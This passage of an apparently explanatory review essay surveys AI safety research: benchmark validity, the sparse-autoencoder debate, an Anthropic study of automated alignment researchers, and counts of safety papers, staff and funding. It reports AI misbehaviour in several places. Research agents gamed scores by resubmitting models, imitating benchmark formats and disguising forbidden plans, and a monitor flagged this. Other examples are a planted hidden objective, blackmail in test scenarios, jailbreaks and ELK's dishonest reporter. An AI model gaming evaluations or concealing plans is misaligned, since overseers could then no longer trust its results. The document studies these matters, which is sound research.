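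Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning ability than with other measures of bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Companies often report accuracy on BBQ as the only bias result for a new commercial model. Desai and colleagues don't take weak agreement between safety benchmarks as proof that they are badly made, since a concept like bias may have several unrelated parts.

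Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four safety tests for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools. One of these tests, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Suppose a model calls every record unsafe. It catches them all, and its alarms are correct as often as records really are unsafe, which is 52.7% of the time. Its score is then

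F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

This beats five of the 21 real models, all of which can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

The link with capability depended on the scoring rule. Balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe records equally, had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard knowledge test, but the share of safe records that a model labelled safe had a correlation of only 0.16. With just the first nine models, the latter correlation had been 0.85. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety tests also vanished when the number of models rose from seven to 18. In the invented example above, four of the 24 possible orders give a correlation of at least 0.8, so a result that high would arise by chance one time in six. Ren and colleagues had 26 chat models, which is better, but their exact figures still depend on which models they chose.

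Some measures of misbehaviour seem separate from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models use dangerous abilities in simulated tasks, and found only a weak link with general capability. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail people or leak information. But a benchmark that doesn't measure capability may not measure safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the *Safetywashing* data to compare the benchmarks that had looked distinct from capability. Many of them correlated little with one another, although three jailbreak tests clearly agreed. A company could therefore improve its model's score on one benchmark without showing customers much about how the model would do on the others.

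### Sparse autoencoders as a research bet

Interpretability researchers have compared sparse autoencoders, a popular tool in their field, with simpler methods. A sparse autoencoder takes the thousands of numbers that make up a model's internal activity at one moment and rebuilds them from a few features in a large dictionary. Researchers look at the texts that activate each feature and give it a label, such as "mentions of living rooms". The most ambitious hope was for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts, which people could search for dangerous ones, including those nobody had anticipated.

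Nobody has a true list of a model's features to check an autoencoder's results against, so researchers mostly judged autoencoders by how well they rebuilt the model's original activity. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues observe in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that this measure is easy to improve but may have little to do with understanding the model. This is close to what Wentworth means by streetlighting. They proposed a harder test in which autoencoders do a practical job that simpler methods can also do.

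The researchers tested autoencoders on probing, which means training a small classifier to detect a fact from a model's internal activity. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and ran them mainly on Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. The main comparison was with a linear probe, which adds up the raw values of that activity using learned weights. An autoencoder probe used only the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

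To make the comparison fair, they imagined someone who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on a validation set, and applies it to fresh examples. They asked whether this person would do better with autoencoder probes in the toolkit. When there was plenty of clean data, the person would choose an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse overall. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected autoencoders to help more in difficult conditions, so they also tried the following:

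- very few training examples, sometimes only two
- one answer much rarer than the other
- wrong labels on up to half of the training examples
- test examples unlike the training ones, such as text in another language

In the first three conditions, autoencoders brought no meaningful improvement on average, and in the fourth they often did worse than linear probes. Simple methods were also about as good at exposing faulty datasets, which had seemed to be a strength of autoencoders. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers, who had wanted autoencoders to succeed, recall that promising early results repeatedly misled them and that the advantage disappeared each time they found a strong enough baseline.

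Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a similar experience when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Linear probes worked very well and needed little compute, while autoencoders did worse. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving basic research on autoencoders lower priority.

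### What the probe tests can settle

Sam Marks of Anthropic thought the DeepMind team was drawing the wrong conclusion. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe at this job. The probe tests measure whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on only a few concepts, and it might not, even if autoencoders had found all the right ones. Another commenter added that an autoencoder never rebuilds the activity exactly, so its probe starts with less information. The model's own concept of harmful intent may also differ slightly from the one people used to label the data, the commenter said, and an autoencoder that correctly found the model's concept would then score worse. The commenter suggested testing whether autoencoders help to predict what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse.

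A DeepMind researcher answered that losing narrowly would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggested the autoencoders had missed the right concepts. He also said that autoencoders had failed at other practical tasks, such as removing knowledge from a model, and had known defects, such as missing features. Their few successes seemed contrived or were limited to suggesting hypotheses. He thought that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find a use for them.

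Later evidence supports the charge that autoencoders miss features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, tested four leading designs on artificial data in which the researchers knew every true feature. Three of the designs found only 7–9% of the features, yet scored well on the standard measure of success, reproducing about 71% of the variation in the data.

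Anthropic's 2025 search for a hidden objective is the best-known positive result. Its researchers trained a model to seek high scores from the reward models that developers use in RLHF, even where those scores are mistaken. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using autoencoders among other methods. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not see its internal activity or training data, failed. So investigators with good access can find an objective that colleagues have planted, which is useful evidence for auditing in general. It is weaker evidence for autoencoders, because searching the training data by meaning also worked well. Marks says this shows that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised.

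Marks had another example in which interpretability seemed to do something special. A classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender, because gender and profession are correlated in its training data. His group used autoencoder features to remove gender from the classifier without any examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive, but he still thinks the general problem is real. He asks, for example, how anyone could separate a model's tendency to say what it believes from its tendency to say what people believe, if all the training examples reward both. ELK's jewel example describes the same difficulty. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating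 the missing examples as into interpretability.

The DeepMind team kept studying models' internals but changed how it chose projects. In late 2025 it argued for "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers start from an important safety problem, measure progress on a concrete task and use the simplest method that works. The record of autoencoders partly supports the complaint about value, since a popular programme has delivered much less than its supporters hoped. But safety researchers also tested their own tool, published the disappointing results and moved on to other work, which is not what one would expect from Wentworth's account, in which visible output keeps a line of work alive regardless of its value.

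### AI researchers against human researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether AI systems can do alignment research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, picked ten known failures:

- agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs
- giving in to jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in a document
- seeking power
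- deceiving people
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a flawed measure of success
- hiding uncertainty

Anthropic's blog carries the same study under the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, without the limit to "well-characterized" failures.

For each failure, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any result. Once a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it for scoring. The agents could read one another's results. They couldn't see the test questions or train the model to copy a stronger one.

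The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. Because a geometric mean multiplies the shares together, a method that closes 80% of the gap on two of three benchmarks and none of it on the third scores zero, although its ordinary average is 53%. This discourages tricks that work on only one test. The evaluation also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

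The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. This design avoids the main weakness exposed by *Safetywashing*, because each comparison starts with the same model, so the gains can't come from switching to a more capable one.

### The human comparison

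The human participants were 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field, who had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the AI researchers closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, and the people received $150.

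Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison, mainly because the humans never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and reported the best, which exaggerates the result even when nothing has improved. If 150 methods are equally good and chance moves their scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 5 points too high on average. With about four human ideas per failure, the same effect adds only about 2 points. Chance variation of this size could not explain a gap like the one on deception, but the agents' opportunity to try again might. Chen and colleagues also note that researchers at leading companies might have had better ideas, given more time and stronger incentives.

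In a separate comparison, agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. Every run began with a survey of the published literature, so the agents in both groups may still have benefited from human research.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported a similar success earlier in 2026 in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their AI agents did better than human researchers at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, the problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had worked on. Results on that problem can also be scored clearly.

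### Easy problems or working methods?

A critic like Wentworth could read the August study as confirming that the field has been working on easy problems. An AI system reduced ten alignment failures by running one half-hour experiment after another on models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model, trained on around 2,400 examples, had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. If a few thousand simple examples can achieve most of that result, the critic might question the value of years of human effort on the same failures.

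But the agents mostly built on what people had already found. Of their methods for reducing flattery of users, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, which extends a technique that human researchers published in 2023. To counter jailbreaks, they combined safety training with a 2024 interpretability finding that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from the work on flattery, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They ran each version only once, so the drop is merely suggestive, but it is what one would expect if earlier safety research had produced methods that work.

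Both readings can be right. A problem may be easy now because people did the hard part earlier, and the study can't separate the two readings without agents that have never read the literature. The study also doesn't establish how much the fixes are worth. The early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training, and the 65% covers only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements persist after long further training on other tasks, which developers routinely do.

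A monitor also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. In others, it had imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is limited reassurance about agents that would try harder.

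### Problems that nobody can score

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they have public benchmarks. They say success is much harder to judge on problems such as scalable oversight and ELK, and they don't claim that their result extends to those problems. Critics such as Wentworth and Soares think the core problems are at least as hard to judge.

More computing power wouldn't close this gap. If an AI researcher worked on ELK's jewel example and people who saw only the camera image scored the results, a dishonest reporter could get full marks. A hidden benchmark labelled in the same way would also score this as a success. Bowkis and colleagues fear this kind of undetected error.

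Controlled tests also miss failures that are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and those that appear only after an agent has worked for days, since nobody can run hundreds of such experiments quickly. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training a forecaster on earlier generations of models to predict the next generation's new failures, so that researchers can build tests for them in advance. That could work if each generation fails in ways that resemble the last. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, the forecaster will have no earlier examples of the most important failure to train on.

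## Counts of papers, people and money

Controlled tests each cover one method or benchmark. People have counted papers, staff and grants to find out how the whole field divides its effort. Two large counts of papers appeared in 2026.

### How much AI research is about safety

One count covers the 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety class covered work on advanced systems and misalignment. Its share rose from 0.3% (9 papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026. The 2026 figures don't include NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

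In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from four machine learning conferences, three on language processing and three on ethics. One language model screened every abstract and kept borderline papers. A second model reread the 3,172 possible safety papers and removed those in which safety was a side topic, leaving 2,182. Safety rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics for the first time. The overall ethics share stayed at about 5–7%, so safety did not grow by displacing ethics, although the ethics share at the machine learning and language conferences fell to 4.2%.

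The two counts agree closely, with safety at 1.5% of papers in 2023 and about 4% in 2024. But they aren't independent, because they share about 41,000 papers, use nearly the same four classes, and were both made with DeepSeek's language models. If those models tend to misread a certain kind of abstract, both counts will contain the error.

A different definition of safety gives very different results. Roytburg and Miller, whose work on the divide between safety and ethics is discussed above, had classified many of the same papers, and they counted robustness and the explanation of ordinary systems as safety. Silva and Oduro compared the two sets of labels and found that, of 1,882 papers Roytburg and Miller called safety, their own screen had given only 27% that label. It put about a third in reliability, about a third in general machine learning and the rest in ethics.

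The broadest definition comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO includes any research focused on making AI systems do their intended jobs in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This covers explainability, undesired bias and robustness to noisy data, as well as alignment. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of AI research.

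ETO has since published figures for 2019 to 2024. They include no overall share for safety, but one can work it out. ETO found 11,829 safety articles with American authors and gives these as 21% of the total. For AI research as a whole, ETO found 459,932 articles with Chinese authors, or 25%. So

safety articles ≈ 11,829 / 0.21 ≈ 56,000

all AI articles ≈ 459,932 / 0.25 ≈ 1,840,000

and safety is about 3% of AI research. The rise from 2% may be partly due to rounding and to changes in ETO's database.

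ETO's definition is the broadest, but it gives a lower share than the latest conference figures because ETO compares safety with every English-language article on AI. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that nearly 200,000 of these are on medical uses, and few of those would be submitted to ICML. ETO also averages over six years, which hides the recent growth. Silva and Oduro's average over their own six years is 3.1%, almost the same as ETO's, but this is a coincidence, since they found about 2,000 papers and ETO found about 56,000.

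ETO's figures confirm that safety research is growing faster than AI research in general, including in all nine countries for which ETO lists both growth rates. Large companies also devote a higher than average share of their AI articles to safety, in ETO's broad sense of the term. The share is 7% at Microsoft and 9% at IBM.

In all these counts, more than nine in ten papers are about something other than AI safety. That supports the complaint that AI researchers pay the subject little attention, though it doesn't establish what the right share would be. The complaint was also much easier to defend in 2019 than it is now.

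### What the safety papers are about

Both teams also had a model assign each safety paper to one main topic.

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, ten venues, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 28.2% (657) | 34.9% (761) |
| Alignment training | 19.6% (457) | 18.2% (398) |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 12.3% (286) | 19.3% (422) |
| Adversarial robustness (withstanding hostile inputs) | 12.8% (298) | 5.8% (127) |
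| Safeguards | 8.5% (199) | 5.7% (124) |
| Scalable oversight | 7.0% (164) | 5.2% (113) |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | no such category | 4.2% (91) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 2.4% (55) | 0.5% (11) |
| Monitoring | 2.3% (53) | 0.8% (18) |
| Multi-agent safety | 1.9% (45) | 0.9% (19) |
| Scheming and deception | 1.5% (34) | 0.6% (14) |
| Agent foundations | 1.2% (27) | 1.7% (37) |
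| Policy and governance | 1.1% (26) | 1.0% (21) |
| Control (limiting the harm a system could do even if it tried) | 0.4% (9) | 0.1% (2) |
| Biorisk | 0.1% (3) | under 0.1% (1) |
| Other | 0.6% (15) | 1.1% (23) |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count. Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together make up 1.3%, though they are much closer to the catastrophes that people in the field warn about. The same four areas make up 4.3% of the three-conference count, or 101 papers.

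Part of that gap comes from the years covered. Papers from 2026 make up 43% of the safety papers in the three-conference count, and the other count includes none. Research on scheming and dangerous capabilities started from almost nothing, so a later count should find more of it. But the difference in years probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Silva and Oduro found 28 such papers through 2025, at all ten venues. If both classifiers worked alike, at least 73 of the other team's 101 papers would have to date from 2026 (apart from any from 2019). If all 73 did, they would be 7.3% of that year's safety papers, a very steep rise.

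The classifiers probably differ too. Silva and Oduro have separate categories for harm evaluations and for audits, which may include papers that the other model put under dangerous capabilities. The boundaries between such categories are unclear. For example, red-teaming and adversarial robustness together make up 25% of the safety papers in both counts, but Silva and Oduro's model put most of these under red-teaming, while the other model split them about evenly. The choice of venues also matters, since about 41% of Silva and Oduro's collection comes from AAAI (a broad AI conference), the ethics venues and language conferences, where researchers may prefer other topics.

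### Do these shares show a preference for easy problems?

A critic like Wentworth could say the table proves the point. Researchers can attack a chatbot and publish the results within months, and there are hundreds of papers on red-teaming. Agent foundations is much harder to make progress on, and it accounts for under 2% of both counts.

The most serious problem with this inference is that a paper's topic doesn't show how hard the work is. Interpretability, the largest topic in both counts, is the one topic Wentworth exempted from his criticism. An interpretability paper may be a routine application of an existing tool or an attempt to find out whether a model has hidden goals. A biorisk paper may present a multiple-choice test. The compilers of the three-conference count considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, which would have been closer to what critics want to know,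 but found that language models judged it poorly and that human judgements could contradict one another.

A topic's share of papers can also fall without its output falling. In Silva and Oduro's count, agent foundations went from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, but the number of papers went from 6 to about 8 while the total grew from 34 to 1,282. This fits the version of the selection model in which newcomers arrive every year and mostly take up other problems. It fits equally well with the view that new researchers chose those problems because they matter more.

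Both counts of conference papers also leave out much of the field's work, because they exclude preprints, company reports and forum posts. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists among Google DeepMind's recent work the forum post on its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders and a test of whether models can act stealthily. MIRI stopped publishing by default in 2018, and researchers who find a way for AI to help with biological weapons have good reason not to publish the details.

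Staff numbers give some idea of how much this matters. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists about 600 full-time technical safety researchers by organisation. About a sixth of them, 100 people, work at METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which it lists under evaluations. Yet dangerous-capability evaluations are at most 2.4% of conference papers, so the paper counts probably give a false impression that this topic is neglected. Agent foundations looks neglected by both measures, since the three active organisations in that category have 8 people between them, just over 1% of the total. These comparisons are crude because each organisation gets only one category, so all 40 people it lists at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers.

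### How reliable the labels are

Silva and Oduro checked their labels by having a model from another company, Google's Gemma 4, repeat the work on a sample. They report plain agreement and Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the models always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. The models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on whether the paper's safety or ethics concern was more than a side note, but kappa was only 0.46. Most papers pass this test, so two models labeling at random with the same frequencies would still agree about 72% of the time, and 85% is less than halfway from 72% to 100%. Silva and Oduro also report a Gwet's AC1 of 0.79, a statistic that is less sensitive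 to lopsided labels.

Agreement on broad groups of topics was 85%, with a kappa of 0.83, so the table's general picture is unlikely to be badly wrong. But red-teaming and adversarial robustness are in the same broad group, so this check can't show which model divided them correctly. Labelling errors would distort the smallest categories most. Relabelling ten papers as control would multiply Silva and Oduro's figure for that category by six.

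One of the two researchers then read the abstracts on which the models had disagreed and made 131 judgements, siding with the original label in 73% of them. At the first stage, the original label was right in only 12 of 30 disagreements, but every error was a paper that the model had kept and should have dropped, so the second stage could still remove it. Nobody reviewed the papers on which the models agreed, so any mistakes they share are still in the count.

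### The charge that safety research neglects people

Silva and Oduro think AI safety researchers measure models and neglect the people AI systems affect. They aren't worried that the field avoids the hard parts of alignment.

| Evidence used | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
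| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. The safety figure barely changed as the field grew.

Silva and Oduro are mainly concerned with racism against Black people. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats the white middle-class man as if he were humanity. They suggest that safety researchers do something similar by calling a harm a catastrophe if it would reach that man and bias if it mostly falls on Black people. Silva and Oduro stated in advance which results would count against their argument, such as safety papers using audits and participants about as often as ethics papers did, and found none of them. Eight of the 2,182 safety abstracts mentioned race and none named Black communities. Even papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training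 harm speakers of African American English presented this as an ethics problem.

Some of these findings follow from the definitions, as Silva and Oduro partly accept. They classify most work on social bias in language models as ethics, so few papers about race could have remained in the safety class. They also don't count catastrophic risk by itself as harm to people, so an abstract about stopping a chatbot from helping terrorists to kill thousands might not count as being about harm to people. The wording of the abstracts is better evidence. Of 254 papers about race in either class, only 3 described racial harm in safety terms. This is convincing evidence that safety research and research on racism use separate vocabularies, but weaker evidence about whose lives safety researchers value.

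A safety researcher would probably reply that automated tests suit the field's questions. Nobody can recruit people harmed by an AI system escaping control, because that hasn't happened on any scale, and interviews with users won't reveal whether a model has a hidden goal. Extinction would also kill everyone, whatever their race. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called replacement by a more intelligent machine "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

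The reply works for research on loss of control, but much of the table is about chatbots that people use every day. Researchers who train a model to refuse harmful requests can check which users it wrongly refuses, and those who reduce flattery can test whether users then make better decisions. Such studies take longer than running a benchmark, but they don't need a theory of superintelligence. Skipping them because a benchmark is quicker is also streetlighting, though of a different kind from the one Wentworth describes.

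The figures can't show that this is the reason, because Silva and Oduro compare safety papers with ethics papers and don't report how often ordinary machine learning papers use participants. About 97% of the safety papers appeared at machine learning and language conferences, where researchers usually judge a method by its benchmark scores. Safety researchers may rarely use participants because other researchers at those conferences rarely do.

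### How many people work on safety

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued from headcounts that the world was not taking AI alignment seriously. He accepted an estimate of about 300 full-time technical safety researchers and thought there were plausibly 100,000 capabilities researchers, or roughly 300 for every safety researcher. OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven of the company's roughly 400 people.

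He was still optimistic. He thought the effort put into alignment by then would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so the lack of a solution was almost no evidence that the problem couldn't be solved. He wanted billion-dollar projects and the world's best machine learning researchers. This partly answers the complaint about value, because a field can't deliver much if hardly anyone works in it. One reader objected that the solution might not exist, and that the appearance of progress would encourage companies to race ahead.

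*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 600 technical researchers and 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy in 2025, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The figure for each organisation is an intuitive guess based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

The headcounts are probably too low, especially for the large companies. The list has 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic, but one commenter thought DeepMind had more than 40. Another noticed that successive versions of the estimate had always revised past years upwards, and inferred that the current one might be too low by 50–100%, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. Part of the upward revision is due to the new version's assumption that each organisation had its present staff from the day it was founded.

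A newspaper count gives a higher figure for the companies. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 373 people working on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, many times the number in the other list. The two counts clearly use different definitions of safety work. Replacing the other list's 85 people at these companies with Olson's 373 would bring the technical total to nearly 900, but some of her 373 may work on policy or everyday moderation.

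The best estimate of the number of people in technical safety research is between 600 and 1,200. Nobody has a good recent count of all AI researchers to compare it with. Aschenbrenner's figure of 100,000 was a guess. A commenter on the 2025 estimate thought capabilities research was growing by 30–40% a year while technical safety staff grew by 21%. At those rates, the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers would rise by about 7–16% a year.

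Whether a thousand people is too few depends on the problem. In the same discussion, one commenter said for comparison that Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone, while the Human Genome Project involved about 3,000 researchers and the Apollo programme 400,000 people. These figures are only rough, since they came from a chatbot. The commenter suggested that a few thousand talented people can solve a major technical problem. Another replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

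### How much money goes into it

Money is even harder to count. The grant platform Manifund lists philanthropic funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), but it describes the figures as often best guesses, and some grants appear twice because funders give through one another. The most prominent funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave away around $1 billion in 2025, according to an earlier copy of the bulletin, but that covers all its causes, and it doesn't publish every AI safety grant. Longterm Wiki, which collects facts about the field, lists $63.6 million for Coefficient Giving in 2024. It labels this as money raised, but its source is an overview of AI safety funding, so the figure is more likely what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety.

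*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments that a single research organisation obtained in 2025 from Coefficient Giving and others. Together, these figures suggest that philanthropists give AI safety at least tens of millions of dollars a year, but they don't support a more exact estimate.

There seem to be no reliable totals for what companies and governments spend on safety research. For governments, staff numbers give a rough idea of scale. The 2025 headcount lists 75 people at Britain's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the American equivalent. For companies, we can at least estimate the order of magnitude. Google DeepMind spent £1.3 billion in 2024, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, excluding most of the computing power for its Gemini models. If it had 40 safety researchers and each cost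 £500,000 a year (an invented figure), they would cost £20 million, or 1.5% of that spending. Including the missing computing power could make the share much lower, unless the safety team also used a lot of it.

### Who is behind the growth

The number of safety papers has grown much faster than the staff of safety organisations. The three-conference count included a full-text search of its safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had a connection with one of them, compared with 150 of the 954 retrievable papers in 2026. The number without a connection rose from 4 to 804, so about 85% of the growth came from outside the organisations and funders on the list.

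The search missed some connections, perhaps a tenth of them, because it covered only the first page and the beginning of the acknowledgments. Correcting for that would add fewer than 20 papers to the 150. A larger uncertainty is who should be on the list, since a university group that works only on safety might not be on it.

Of more than 2,000 papers, 120 acknowledge Open Philanthropy and 10 acknowledge the next most common philanthropic funder. This makes Wentworth's explanation harder to apply, because he blames funders who renew grants when they see results, and safety funders can't have steered researchers they don't pay. If easy problems crowd out hard ones in the other papers, the pressure must come from conference reviewers, universities and employers, who also reward visible results in the rest of machine learning.

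Aschenbrenner wanted to draw machine learning researchers into safety, and many have since moved into the field without a safety funder paying them to. The compilers conclude that funders should now focus less on increasing the number of papers and researchers and more on improving the quality and relevance of existing researchers' work. This advice is harder to follow because no one has a reliable way to score relevance.

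## What safety researchers say about their own field

In spring 2024, AE Studio, a company with its own alignment projects, posted a questionnaire on LessWrong asking safety researchers whether they think their work will be enough. About 125 people answered. Respondents marked statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", then predicted how the alignment community would answer. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) published the results in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*.

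Respondents most often answered "somewhat disagree" when asked whether current research is on track to solve alignment before AGI. They also generally disagreed that current research covers the plausible approaches well. But they were more hopeful about significant progress before AGI than they had expected one another to be. These answers are consistent, because a field can make significant progress on a problem without solving it in time.

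Respondents also rated research directions by how promising they were. From most to least promising, the order was:

1. interpretability and evaluations, which test what models can and will do
2. other prosaic work, such as removing deception or making a model's goals robust
3. getting AI to solve the problem, as OpenAI's Superalignment team planned
4. theory, including provably safe designs and ways to make a system accept correction

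These researchers doubt that the field will succeed but prefer its most popular work, which fits Wentworth's critique. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers favour evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. This is a guess, since the questionnaire didn't ask for reasons. AE Studio also has a stake in this explanation because it promotes neglected approaches, which it says would mostly count as theory.

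Other insiders have made the opposite complaint. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked people in the field what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. Common answers included relying too much on theoretical argument, being too insular, and encouraging a race by supporting the leading AI companies. The interviewer looked for senior people with varied opinions who were easy to reach, so the interviews can't show how common each complaint is across the field.

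Respondents to AE Studio's survey also raised insularity in their written comments. They described a small community in which a few thought leaders have too much influence, and worried that it has no objective measure of research impact and no good way to correct itself. Some thought it might reward good communication over real progress.

### Who answered in 2024

AE Studio offered to donate $40 to a safety organisation for each alignment researcher with current grant funding who answered its survey. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024), 93 people chose where their donation should go, and 37 chose AI Safety Camp, a programme that introduces people to the field. One respondent had found the survey through the camp, which was short of money, and had answered largely for the donation. This person wasn't sure they were an alignment researcher.

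Another reader expected the sample to be junior and only loosely involved in the field. AE Studio replied that only seven respondents had reported involvement with the camp, and that about 80% of the sample had funding and about 75% had done alignment work for more than a year. The list of employers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, but it doesn't show how many respondents worked at each, and most respondents were under 30.

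Experience seems to have affected at least one answer. Over 60% of the sample supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, but one reader of the public data put support at around 55% among respondents who had published a paper and 75% among those who hadn't. Berg and colleagues say their main results held when they filtered the sample in different ways, so the general doubt about the field being on track is probably real, but the sample is too self-selected for the exact proportions to mean much.

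Respondents generally disagreed that researchers should avoid all alignment research that might also advance capabilities. Ngo's history of RLHF describes what can happen when researchers take that risk.

### What "not on track" could mean

A researcher who doubts that the field is on track might think that AGI is coming soon, that too few people work on alignment, or that those people work on the wrong problems. Only the last reason supports Wentworth's complaint. The answers about coverage come closer to it, but a researcher can want more approaches without thinking the existing ones are useless.

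*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) is an example of doubt about time and staff. Its author guesses that alignment is 10–20% done and very unlikely to be finished in time, but isn't convinced that most of the work so far is irrelevant to superintelligence. The essay compares the effort with two older engineering problems:

| Problem | Estimated effort in person-years |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
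| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme | 3.3–3.7 million |
| AI safety and alignment so far | 3,600–27,000 |

The essay takes about 10,000 as a middle figure for AI. If that is 10–20% of the job, another 40,000 to 90,000 person-years remain. Suppose 1,000 people work on it full-time this year and their number grows by 21% a year, the growth rate for technical safety staff in the 2025 headcount. After *n* years they will have contributed

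person-years = 1,000 × (1.21ⁿ − 1) / 0.21

They would reach 40,000 in the twelfth year and 90,000 in the sixteenth. If the growth rate doubled to 42%, they would do so in the ninth and eleventh years. So anyone who expected AGI in seven years would be right to say that the field is not on track, even if every researcher had chosen the right problem. The essay therefore proposes to more than double the growth rate and, if possible, to gain more time before AGI.

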